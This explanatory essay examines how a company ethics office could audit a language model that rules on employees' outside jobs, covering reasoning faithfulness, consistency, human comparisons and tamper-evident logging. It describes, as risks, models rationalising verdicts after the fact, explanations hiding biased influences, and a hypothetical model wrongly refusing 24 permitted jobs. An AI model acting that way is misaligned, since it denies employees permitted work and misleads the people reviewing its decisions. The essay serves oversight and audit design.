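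Human and automated ratings of whether the switches are legitimate differ widely. Three graduate students judged 94.4 per cent of the transitions they saw to be logically justified. An automated scorer, which marked each sequence from 0 to 1 for justified transitions, produced averages of only about 0.19. Sequences without any transition automatically received a 1. These made up 17.7 per cent of Llama's sequences, so they account for 0.177 of its average of 0.191, and the scorer must have rated almost every switch as unjustified. The two measures are too far apart to be tracking the same thing. The students made only 90 judgements, but their ratings are easier to believe than scores that reject nearly every change of perspective.

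Huang and colleagues also tested models that weren't allowed to switch frameworks. Six OpenAI models reached the labelled answer 60.8 per cent of the time when they reasoned in steps and chose their frameworks freely, and 53.4 per cent when the prompt restricted them to one. This suggests that mixing frameworks helps somewhat. However, the second figure is an average over all five frameworks, some of which may suit the test cases badly, so it doesn't show that the best single framework would do worse.

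One warning sign is reasoning that switches between frameworks. When the researchers argued against the models' judgements, the models reported changing their minds in 88.3 per cent of attempts if their reasoning had switched frameworks and 68.3 per cent if it hadn't. The comparison rests on 40 sequences, each challenged in three ways, and hard cases might cause both the switching and the changes of mind.

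An ethics officer can consistently ask both whether the bookkeeping job breaks a rule and whether it would harm the company. The auditor should worry if the model's reasoning relies on rules when it refuses one employee and on consequences when it allows another with the same facts. The auditor has to compare files to find this out, because the reasoning in each could look sensible on its own.

### Reasons that follow the circumstances

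Westover (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Ethics*, claims to have found this kind of opportunism in organisational decisions. The paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review. Westover gave 5,000 invented workplace dilemmas, some about conflicts of interest, to each of three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered "yes" or "no" and then gave a justification of three to five sentences. Westover analysed 14,306 responses.

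Six features of the situation varied, including the company's finances, the severity of the harm and the fairness of the process. Endorsements rose by 12.0 percentage points when money was short and fell by 11.3 when the harm was severe. In the justifications, utilitarian reasoning became 6.7 points more common when money was short, appeals to duty 2.4 points more common when the harm was severe, and appeals to virtue or justice 4.4 points more common when the process was fair. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026) calls this "adaptive rationalization".

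The study's design can't establish rationalisation, because many of the variations change morally relevant facts. In one example, severe harm means the loss of about 500 jobs, while mild harm means small schedule changes for about 15 employees. A good adviser wouldn't give the same answer and the same reasons in both cases. The justifications also came after the verdicts, so different reasons may simply accompany different verdicts. To isolate rationalisation, a study would have to hold the relevant facts fixed and compare justifications for the same verdict.

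The coding of the answers is also doubtful. Westover treats "yes" as endorsing a questionable practice, and the published extraction rule records the first "yes" or "no" in a response. But in the printed example, the question is whether a hospital should tell patients about a medication error, so "yes" is the scrupulous answer.

Some of the reported procedures are also inconsistent. The paper has one author but refers to "two co-authors". It excludes 193 responses for technical errors but also reports that every failed query succeeded on a retry. It gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between several raters of the same items, for responses that had one rater each. Until someone else reproduces the results, an ethics office shouldn't rely on the percentages. The underlying question is still worth asking about the office's own files.

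### What can someone see inside the model?

If the written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what caused the verdict, an alternative is to examine the model's calculation. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this for 54 moral prompts in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recording which neurons were most active while the model ran. A neuron is a small unit of the network whose output rises and falls with the text. An AI system had already labeled each neuron based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

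About 5 per cent of the recorded neurons had labels related to ethics. The most active of these typically ranked third among the recorded neurons on trolley problems and ninth on the other prompts. Some prominent labels instead matched physical details of the story, such as the mechanism that diverts the trolley.

Dasdan and colleagues distinguish how common ethics-related activity is, how highly it ranks, what the model answers, and what contributes to the answer. They measured only the first three, so, as they explain, their results don't establish that the model pays more attention to levers than to morals. A small share of neurons could account for most of the moral influence on the verdict, and a highly active neuron could have no effect on it. They also didn't check the labels on these prompts, and they kept only one response per prompt.

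To show that a model's internal activity causes its answer, a researcher has to change that activity and see whether the answer changes. Huang and colleagues tried a version of this by pushing two models' internal activity towards the pattern found in reasoning that sticks to one framework. Before the intervention, both models were slightly more accurate when their reasoning was consistent. The intervention widened that advantage in Qwen2.5, from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, and removed it in Llama. The comparison is also shaky, because the altered models ran in a compressed form and the originals didn't.

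These methods are a long way from use in an ethics office. They require access to the model's weights, which most hosted models don't provide. In principle, they could reveal a factor that the written reasoning omits, for instance if suppressing the activity associated with an employee's nationality turned refusals into approvals. A list of active neurons in the bookkeeping case, with "accounting" near the top, would not show whether such a factor affected the verdict.

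### Reading the reasons like a court's opinion

Perhaps the auditor is asking for something we don't demand of people. A judge may form a view of a case early and work out the reasons while writing the opinion. An appeal court reviews whether the published reasons are sound in law and support the result, not what went through the judge's mind. The company could likewise argue that how the model produced the word "refuse" doesn't affect whether its explanation justifies refusing the bookkeeping job under the policy.

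*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates whether a reasoning text is faithful from whether it is valid, and a reviewer can often judge validity without knowing whether the text is faithful. *MoReBench* (2025) evaluates the process of moral reasoning as well as its outcome, but leaves open how faithful such texts are. If the explanation in the file misreads the policy or invents a fact, the officer should win the appeal, and the reviewer can decide this without knowing how the model works.

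The argument fails when more than one verdict is defensible. Suppose 15 runs of the bookkeeping case produce 12 refusals and three conditional approvals, all with competent explanations. Each explanation may justify its own verdict, but none of them shows why the purchasing officer got a refusal. The explanations can also omit an improper influence. If the model treats employees with foreign names more harshly, it can still cite the supplier relationship in every refusal, and a reviewer who reads each letter on its own will find nothing wrong. Reviewers could detect the pattern only by comparing similar cases or rerunning the case with the name changed.

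Courts also have safeguards that the model lacks. A judge with a personal interest in a case has to step aside, and in many legal systems the reasons given in one case constrain later decisions. The model's explanation doesn't constrain its next run. The office would have to create that constraint itself by checking whether a reason it relied on in March was applied to everyone it fits.

Reviewers may also be poor at judging reasons on their merits. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people reading models' moral reasoning noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts, and that their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had spotted an error. An ethics officer who already thinks the job should be refused is therefore badly placed to notice what the explanation leaves out. The comparison with a court works best if the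 officer reads the disclosure first, reaches a view, and signs their name to the reasons. The company then defends the officer's judgement, and how the model reached its own matters much less.

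## Is a consistent judgement a sound one, and how consistent are people?

Consistency is no evidence that a judgement is sound, because a model can return the same wrong verdict on every run. An ethics officer who signs the reasons for a verdict is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, including these repeated ones. But people are inconsistent, which makes them an imperfect standard too. Committees that review the same research protocol often reach different opinions, and individuals who answer the same moral question a week apart reverse their answer about one time in seven.

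### Twenty-four wrong refusals

Suppose the company's policy forbids paid work only for current suppliers, and 24 of the year's 300 disclosures concern firms that stopped supplying the company long ago. The model treats all 24 firms as current suppliers and refuses the jobs. Every refusal stays the same across fifteen reruns and after rewording. An auditor who measured only stability would find nothing wrong, even though 24 employees would have given up work that the policy allows.

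Taking a majority vote over several runs wouldn't ensure a sound verdict, because it makes the model's most frequent verdict even more likely, whether right or wrong. With two possible verdicts, if the model gets a case wrong in 20 per cent of runs, the majority of 15 runs is wrong only 0.4 per cent of the time. But if it gets the case wrong in 60 per cent of runs, the majority is wrong 79 per cent of the time.

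Now suppose that four officers share the 24 cases equally, and that each officer, like the model, has a one-in-four chance of misreading "supplier" in this way. The expected number of wrong refusals is six in either arrangement, but the model wrongly refuses either none or all 24. If the officers' mistakes are independent, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one of them misreads the policy, but only a 0.4 per cent chance that all four do. When only one officer is wrong, six employees lose their side jobs while 18 others with the same facts keep theirs, and somebody may notice. When the model is wrong, all 24 lose theirs, so there is no such difference to notice, and a second model might make the same mistake.

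Consistent errors are easier to trace than erratic ones. Once someone finds a consistent error, a change to the prompt may correct it for everyone, and the office can identify the affected employees by searching for former suppliers.

### When one attribute decides

A model can also be consistent because it ignores most of the case. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. Each question described two patients who needed the only available kidney.

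In one experiment, people and language models chose between pairs of patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission, which makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people with 30 rounds from each model. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, whatever the other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Like the DeepSeek models, people tended to put age first, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

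A rule based only on age is easy to apply consistently, and rewording a case won't change the decision as long as the ages stay the same. The equivalent in the ethics office would be a rule refusing all outside jobs for purchasing staff.

The human answers don't settle which choices were right. *Who gets the kidney?*, Penn State's account of the study, reports that the participants had no specified medical training (Fetzer, 2026). Giving one consideration absolute priority can also be defensible; for example, a company might deliberately ban all payments from suppliers. The problem is that a model can apply such a priority when nobody in the company has chosen it.

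In another experiment, models closely matched people on questions where one patient was better placed in every respect and over 90 per cent of people typically agreed. On questions designed to divide opinion, most models often chose a different patient from the one most people chose. An office that checked its model only against easy past cases would miss such differences.

### Coin flips and forced verdicts

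Dickerson and colleagues also used 14 questions about age, drinking and dependants, and asked each model all of them 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3 per cent of their answers, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for the models. The models' figures seem to count departures from each model's own usual choice, since a model that always disagreed with the human majority on even one question would have a rate of at least 7 per cent.

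This comparison sets disagreement between people against variation between runs of one model. Dickerson and colleagues defend it by arguing that an organisation would query a single model repeatedly, so the spread of that model's answers is what matters in practice. The comparison is a reasonable way to test whether a model reflects the range of human opinion, but it can't show whether a model is steadier than a person, because that would require asking the same person twice.

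When the researchers added a coin-flip option, people used it fairly evenly across the questions, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, though still far less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" did not make indecision common.

This reluctance to flip a coin is not a fixed trait of language models, since most configurations in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* nearly always chose random allocation, though the models and questions were different. But a model that always flips a coin is as uniform as one that never does. An office needs a model that flips a coin in the right cases, which is harder to achieve. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 3,960 human decisions, and the models then started flipping coins. But more than 60 per cent of their flips were in cases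 where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

Forcing a model to choose between "allow" and "refuse" can make its judgements look more consistent than the cases warrant. Suppose the policy gives no clear answer on 20 of 100 disclosures. If the model always refuses the unclear ones, all 100 verdicts could be repeatable. If the prompt also permits "refer", the model might refer 14 of the 20 every time and vary between "refer" and "refuse" on the other six. The second prompt is better because officers see most of the doubtful cases, but its repeatability is only 94 per cent, so an office that chose by repeatability alone would choose the first.

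More referrals aren't always better. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer's article that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency, and an office could likewise use referral to avoid making decisions. The office should check whether the referred disclosures are the ones its officers also find difficult.

### Cases with the relevant facts already picked out

Most tests of moral judgement don't test whether a model can identify the morally relevant facts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. With one possible exception, a 2021 study using interactive scenarios, every paper presented cases in which someone had already selected those facts. Snoswell and colleagues liken this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1 per cent. The percentages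 are rhetorical, but the kidney questions illustrate the point, since they describe each patient by three attributes, all of which are meant to be weighed.

The table shows how many of the 69 papers examined various abilities.

| What the papers examined | Papers |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 68 |
| Match with a reference answer | 52 |
| Justifications | 33 |
| Consistency over similar cases or repeated queries | 28 |
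| Weighing of morally relevant features | 23 |
| Whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 |
| Whether the model recognised that it needed more information | 3 |

The count for reasonableness may be generous, because the survey's discussion calls that question "still untouched".

The purchasing officer's disclosure has the same weakness as a test case, because it gives the model the decisive fact that the small firm sells packaging to the company. If it instead only named the firm, and page nine of an attached email thread showed that the officer approves the firm's invoices, a model that missed the email could return "allow" on every run and under every rewording. The standard form suggested earlier for keeping disclosures comparable partly solves this by asking about dealings with the company. But the process then relies on employees, rather than the model, to identify the connection, and they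 must know the answer and be willing to give it.

The office can test whether its model notices such facts by hiding a decisive one in copies of old files and counting how often the verdict changes. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) tests this more directly, with a prompt that asks the model to name up to five morally relevant features of a story, divide 100 points among them, recommend an action, and say what other information might matter. The scores may not show what determined the recommendation, but a reviewer can see whether the invoices are on the list. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) also studies this ability, which the survey calls moral sensitivity.

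### One protocol, many committees

Research ethics committees are a useful human comparison because they make written judgements under shared standards. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed three exercises in which several English committees reviewed the same study. An unfavourable opinion rejects the study, while a provisional one lists concerns that the researchers must address first. The agreement column below, calculated from the opinions, gives the share of all pairs of committees that reached the same opinion.

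| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Sleep boxes for newborns | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Feeding premature infants around transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |

The committees agreed even less about what was wrong. They raised 130 themes about the herbal medicine study, only eight of which came up in more than half the committees. On average, those eight made up 23 per cent of the themes a committee discussed. The equivalent figures were 35 per cent for the sleep boxes and 32 per cent for the feeding trial.

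Three protocols are too few to show how often committees disagree in general, and the herbal medicine study was particularly contentious. In the first two exercises, the committees also knew it was an exercise and couldn't question the researchers.

Ethics decisions on real applications also vary. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a sepsis study for which decisions differed between centres within three countries. In Italy and Israel, decisions differed despite national guidance because local institutions interpreted it differently. People, like models, can read the same written rules in different ways.

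The nearest equivalent for models is agreement between different models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reported 63 to 77 per cent agreement between pairs of models. That figure averages over thousands of Reddit dilemmas, many of them easy, while the committee figures come from three protocols, so it doesn't show that models agree more than committees do.

### The same person a week later

Test-retest studies, which put the same question to the same person twice, are a closer human counterpart to repeatability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one life to save five. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should not do it" to "definitely should do it", then answered again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make people less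 likely to remember their first answers.

The rating changed in 49 per cent of cases and crossed the midpoint in 14 per cent. These reversals occurred in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the dilemma. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so these were not just small shifts by people near the middle. More than half of the participants reversed at least one answer.

Few of the reversals seem to have followed from new reasons. Only about a fifth came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking or talking about a dilemma. In a third round a week later, people who had already reversed an answer were more likely to do so again.

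One of the six was the footbridge dilemma, which Himmelreich also gave to OpenAI's models. About 10 per cent of people reversed their answer within a week, whereas GPT-4o almost always said no to pushing someone off the bridge. GPT-4o looks more consistent than people on this question, although Himmelreich asked for a yes or no and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used a scale. The human study didn't test rewording, so the comparison covers only repetition.

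The correlations reported for people and models are not comparable because they measure different things. The average correlation between people's first and second ratings was 0.66, within the range of 0.51 to 0.77 that Oliver and colleagues found for models. The human correlation measures whether people who were stricter than others about a dilemma stayed stricter, whereas the models' coefficient measures whether some cases stayed worse than others in one model's ratings. People and models could therefore have the same correlation but differ greatly in how often they changed a verdict.

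Sacrificial dilemmas also don't measure how consistent the company's own officers are. To find out, the company could give each officer 50 old disclosures twice, a month apart and with the names changed, and run the model twice on the same files. The share of verdicts that changed would then be comparable between the officers and the model. If two officers judged the files independently, the company would also learn how often they disagree.

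### Trials in research ethics review

Some researchers hope that language models could make ethics review more uniform. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o extract information from Japanese clinical research documents, running each task ten times. GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants every time with a customised prompt, but between three and eight benefits with standard prompts, averaging 5.3.

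In this case the more consistent answer was probably also the better one. It listed the two benefits that the protocol stated explicitly, while the longer lists included the protection of personal information, which is not really a benefit of taking part. But the customised prompt also specified which sections of the document to read. If a protocol mentioned an important risk in another section, that instruction could make the model miss it on every run.

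In their trial, Fukataki and colleagues called reproducibility "high" if at least eight of ten outputs were fully or partially consistent with the source document, so the scores measure agreement with the source, not consistency between runs. They gave GPT-4 that rating on the research objectives even though only three of its ten summaries were fully accurate. A single assessor made the judgements, and the researchers did not compare the outputs with a committee's assessment.

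*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* is closer to an audit. It used 32 standard queries to check the participant information in six clinical trial applications against Health Research Authority standards, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot. Both evaluations tested document checks, so neither shows whether a model can decide if a study should go ahead.

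### Does human inconsistency lower the bar?

Human inconsistency is a good argument against demanding perfect consistency from a model. If two officers would disagree on a fifth of difficult disclosures, the company can't reasonably reject a model because its verdict changes on a tenth of them. It should compare the model with the people who would otherwise decide, since a purchasing officer's outcome can also depend on how strict the reviewer is and whether the reviewer is having a bad day.

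However, questioning people can change the outcome for good reasons. In the feeding trial, ten of the twelve committees initially asked for a written response, and eight of those then gave a favourable opinion. Nine committees had objected to a statement about the benefits of taking part in research, and eight of them accepted different wording. All three committees that rejected the trial thought its opt-out consent, which enrolled infants unless their parents objected, was ethically invalid. A model can answer questions too, but its reply may not explain the earlier verdict.

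A person can also answer for a decision. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The company could accept that and still use a model whose verdicts were good enough, as long as someone else held the responsibility. But it couldn't cite the model's low flip rate as an answer when the purchasing officer asks who made the decision.

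Disagreement between officers is also useful because, as the former-supplier example showed, it can expose a mistake that a uniform procedure would hide. It is less likely to do so if all the officers learned the policy from the same mistaken training course. It also doesn't help an employee who gets a wrong answer from one officer and never learns that a colleague got a different answer from another.

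### Disagreement worth keeping

Some variation between people may not be error. Snoswell and colleagues draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions even after careful thought. They suggest judging a model by its consistency across similar cases, and also by whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

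Averaging can also produce a position that makes no sense. Suppose the policy requires refusal only if the outside firm is a significant supplier and the employee can influence its orders. Three officers consider the bookkeeping job.

| | Significant supplier? | Influence over orders? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second officer | yes | no | no |
| Third officer | no | yes | no |
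| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each officer is consistent, but a majority accepts each ground for refusal and a majority rejects the refusal. Reporting only the two-to-one vote would hide the officers' disagreement about whether the firm is significant and how much influence the employee has. The company could investigate both questions.

Dickerson and colleagues recommend that systems used in ethically sensitive decisions show several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies. Rerunning one model is a poor way to get those frequencies. A split of 12 refusals to three conditional approvals shows how that model samples its answers, not how people would divide, and in the kidney study the models' answers varied far less than people's did. To find out whether reasonable people disagree about the purchasing officer's job, the company has to ask several of them.

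Reasonable disagreement also doesn't excuse treating two employees differently on the same facts. A coin toss may be a fair way to choose between two patients with equal claims to a single kidney, but when two employees ask to take identical bookkeeping jobs, the company can allow both or refuse both. If its officers disagree, it can record the minority's reasons, settle the question in the policy, and apply the answer to everyone.

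## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

To reconstruct the purchasing officer's refusal, an auditor needs the exact text sent to the model, everything it returned, the settings used, and a record of what people did with the output. The ethics office has to save all this as it happens, because it can't count on the provider to supply it when an appeal arrives seven months later.

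### Reconstruction and replay

Reconstructing a decision means showing from the records what happened, while replaying it means submitting the recorded input again and getting the recorded output. With a hosted model, the office can usually only reconstruct a decision, because it doesn't control the arithmetic on the provider's servers or any instructions the provider adds, and the provider may have retired the model by the time anyone appeals. The office has a better chance of replaying a decision if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

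Replay's main advantage is that it tests whether the log is complete. If the recorded input, seed and software reproduce the recorded output exactly, the office is very unlikely to have left out anything that affected it. With reconstruction alone, the auditor has to trust that nothing is missing. Most appeals don't need replay, though, because the purchasing officer wants to know whether the model had the right facts and the current policy, and whether anybody read the case. A good record can show this.

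Neither method traces a decision back to the model's training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses "traceability" to mean linking an output to the training data behind it, and reports that language models can't currently do this. The office can therefore show which policy the model received, but not where the model learned to treat suppliers as a problem.

### One complete record

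The values in this example are invented. The office's software should write and timestamp each part of the record when the event it describes occurs.

| Field | Purchasing officer's case | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Original case file | Disclosure 147, received 9 March, with attachments | What did the employee tell the company? |
| Retrieved documents | Copy of the supplier register entry, 11 March | What other facts did the model have, and were they correct? |
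| Prompt version and hash | Version 14, its hash, and a link to its approval | Which instructions applied, and did anyone alter them after approval? |
| Exact text sent | The whole request, as it left the office | Did the model receive the complete case? |
| Model snapshot | Dated name, request number and any configuration code from the provider | Which model answered? |
| Settings | Medium effort, limit of 2,000 tokens | Did the procedure change while the prompt stayed the same? |
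| Raw output | Full text of both runs | What did the model write? |
| Parsed verdict | "Refuse", extracted by parser version 3 | Did the software read the answer correctly? |
| Retries and discarded runs | Run 1 hit the length limit with no verdict; run 2 gave "refuse" | Did anyone, or any rule, choose between several answers? |
| Reviewer's identity | The ethics officer's staff number | Who can answer for the decision? |
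| Reviewer's action and reasons | Opened 12 March at 14:02, accepted at 14:09, three sentences of reasons | Did a person consider the case? |
| Final decision | Refusal letter, 13 March | Did the employee receive the decision that the officer approved? |

The office should save the exact text sent to the model, even if it already has the prompt and the case file, because software assembles the request from several parts and may shorten them to fit. If it drops everything after page eight of an attachment, the case file will still contain an email on page nine that the model never received. The office should also save copies of retrieved documents, since a link to the supplier register will show the auditor October's entry instead of March's.

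The parsed verdict needs its own field because parsers make mistakes. A parser that takes the first permitted verdict it finds would record "I cannot allow this job" as "allow". An auditor with both the raw output and the parsed verdict can find that error and then look for other employees it affected.

### The runs that nobody kept

A log without retries lets someone choose the answer. Suppose the model again has a 0.70 chance of refusing the bookkeeping job and a 0.30 chance of allowing it with conditions. An officer who likes the employee reruns the case until the milder verdict appears. The chance of getting it at least once in five runs is

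$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$$

If the office keeps only the last run, the file contains one conditional approval, and the auditor cannot tell whether it was the first answer. An officer who wanted a refusal could get one even more easily.

Retries can distort results unintentionally. Conditional approvals have to list their conditions, so they are longer and more likely to hit the length limit. Suppose the model leans towards refusal in 70 per cent of runs and conditional approval in the other 30 per cent. If half of the conditional approvals hit the limit and the software retries until it gets a complete answer, refusals make up 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15), or 82 per cent, of final verdicts. An auditor who can see the discarded runs will notice that nearly all of them were heading for approval, and the office can raise the limit.

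### A chain of three entries

A complete log is still weak evidence if someone can quietly edit it. Ojewale and colleagues address this with a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Their software uses SHA-256, a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The hash of entry $i$ covers both its content $e_i$ and the hash of the entry before it:

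$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". Here are three entries from the bookkeeping case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1: no verdict | GENESIS | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Run 2: refuse | 3fa1 | b72c |
| 3 | Officer accepts the refusal | b72c | 08de |

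Now someone changes entry 2 to "allow with conditions". The auditor's software checks the log by recalculating every hash from the top. Entry 1 still gives 3fa1, but entry 2 now gives, say, 51c9, which doesn't match the stored b72c, so the software reports a mismatch. A more careful forger also replaces b72c with 51c9 in entry 2. That entry then passes, but entry 3 still lists b72c as its previous hash, so the software reports a mismatch at entry 3 instead.

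Calculating the hashes requires no secret, so a forger who can rewrite the whole file can also repair entry 3, and the altered log then passes every check. A copy of the old final hash, 08de, exposes the forgery if it is held by someone who can't edit the log. The same copy reveals deletions from the end, which the chain alone can't show because entries 1 and 2 are still a valid chain without entry 3. Ojewale and colleagues claim that rechecking the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, which is too strong for their simple version. They also suggest cryptographic signatures and external timestamps, and the ethics office needs a safeguard of this kind. Emailing the latest hash to the external auditor every evening would be enough for a few hundred cases a year.

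A chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the software discards run 1 before writing anything, the log starts at run 2 and shows no sign of the missing run. A chain also preserves false entries, such as an officer's untrue claim to have read a file. To make omissions easier to detect, the office can log each request before sending it and each answer when it returns, so that a lost answer leaves a visible gap. It can also compare its log with the provider's usage figures. If the log contains 300 requests and the provider counted 412, someone has to explain the other 112. Neither check will detect an officer who first tries the case in a personal chatbot account.

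### Recording changes to the procedure

The record of a case depends on records of the procedure used to decide it. Noting that a case used version 14 of the prompt is of little use unless the office can show who approved that version and when it went live. The audit-trail architecture that Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 puts both kinds of record in one log.

It has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of software report events as they occur, such as a new prompt template, a changed setting or a request to the model. People also use a command-line tool to add approvals, waivers that permit a departure from normal controls, and attestations that something is true. Each of these entries records the person responsible, the reasons, the scope and any conditions. The store layer adds events to the hash chain. In the use layer, an auditor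 checks the chain, filters it by model or deployment, and compares the configuration on two dates.

Every event has the same eleven basic fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event and two hashes, plus an optional signature. An industry or company can add further rules. For example, the ethics office might require an approval to appear in the log before any new prompt goes live. The software can then detect violations without a human reading the log.

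Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the design works, but it is not a complete governance system. For requests to a running model, it records hashes, response times and, optionally, a short preview of the text. That would not be enough for the purchasing officer's appeal, because a hash can confirm which document the model received but can't be used to recover its text. The office has to store the full text somewhere else. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. If the log showed that refusals doubled after version 14 went live, the office would still have to rerun old cases under both versions to find out whether the prompt was responsible.

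### Which prompt was live on 12 March?

Prompts are easy to edit, which makes old versions hard to recover. In their review *Prompt Governance?* (June 2026), Neumann, Sargeant and Singh compared claims about system prompts and similar instructions in 287 research papers with what policymakers expect. They report that disclosing a prompt achieves less when its owner revises it frequently, because outsiders can't reconstruct which version was active at a given moment. Published instructions may also be incomplete, and several organisations (for example, the model's developer, a software vendor and the customer) can each add a layer of instructions without seeing the others' layers.

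Some official guidance leaves the same gap. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, developers of the most advanced models include the system prompt in a specification for evaluators. According to the review, the code doesn't require version numbers, a change log or a fresh evaluation when the prompt changes. An Australian government trial of language models on procurement applications comes closer to what an ethics office needs, because it keeps models, prompts and data sets under change control. The agency hopes that this will make its results replicable, but change control alone supports reconstruction rather than replay.

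As well as storing every version of the prompt, the system must record which version it used in each case. Suppose an officer saves version 14 on 2 March, and the technical team switches it on for half the cases on 10 March and for the rest on 16 March. On 12 March both the old and new versions are in use, so neither the date of saving nor the date of release shows which one was used for the bookkeeping job. The hash in the case record identifies the version, as long as the software calculates it from the prompt it is about to send. A version label copied from a settings file could be out of date.

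Neumann and colleagues also warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to follow a principle but the model's behaviour doesn't. Even a complete archive of prompts shows only what the office told the model to do, so the tests described earlier are still needed to check whether the model did it.

### Reading the prompt sentence by sentence

An auditor can also use an archived prompt to ask whether each instruction belongs there. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) offers a method for this. It divides a system prompt into short passages, usually single sentences, and marks each relevant one as protective of users (+1) or problematic (−1) on one or more of eight dimensions: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe actions, users' control over the interaction, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness.

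The review has three rounds. A language model proposes labels, trained annotators remove those that the text doesn't support and add any the model missed, and three experts decide the final labels. A problematic label is kept only if all three experts agree, because a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

Lin and colleagues applied the method to leaked or published prompts from 88 commercial products. They assigned 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight dimensions, and 34 had at least one problematic instruction. The count of 34 is probably too low because of the unanimity rule. The number of protective sentences isn't a good score, because longer prompts have more room for them and average prompt length more than tripled between 2024 and 2025.

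The bigger problem for the ethics office is that Lin and colleagues exclude "core logic", meaning instructions that the product couldn't work without, because they treat these as design decisions. This exclusion is reasonable for a general chatbot, but in the office's prompt the core logic is the ethical content, including the definition of a supplier and the grounds for refusal. An auditor who applied the method as published would skip the sentences that determined the outcome of the purchasing officer's case.

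The office can keep the sentence-by-sentence procedure but have reviewers identify the clause of the company's policy that authorises each sentence and the person who approved it. They would find a clause for "Refuse paid work for a current supplier". But a technician might have added "When in doubt, refuse" only to get shorter answers, with no clause behind it, and that sentence could have decided many cases.

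### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit, public benefits, law enforcement and justice. The employment systems include those used for recruitment and for decisions that affect promotion, dismissal or the terms of a working relationship. A tool that tells employees whether they may keep a second job plausibly falls under "terms", but this isn't settled. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

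Three articles deal with logs.

| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

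The manufacturing company may have all three duties. Under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if the system is for its own use. A company that turns a general model into a conflict-of-interest tool could therefore be both the provider and the deployer of that tool.

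Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use, but it doesn't list the fields in the record above. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* explains, the contents depend on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, logs of inputs, outputs and model versions aren't enough to comply, and that the record must also cover who delegated what and how people exercised oversight. This is an interpretation by researchers rather than a court, but the reviewer's fields would partly meet it.

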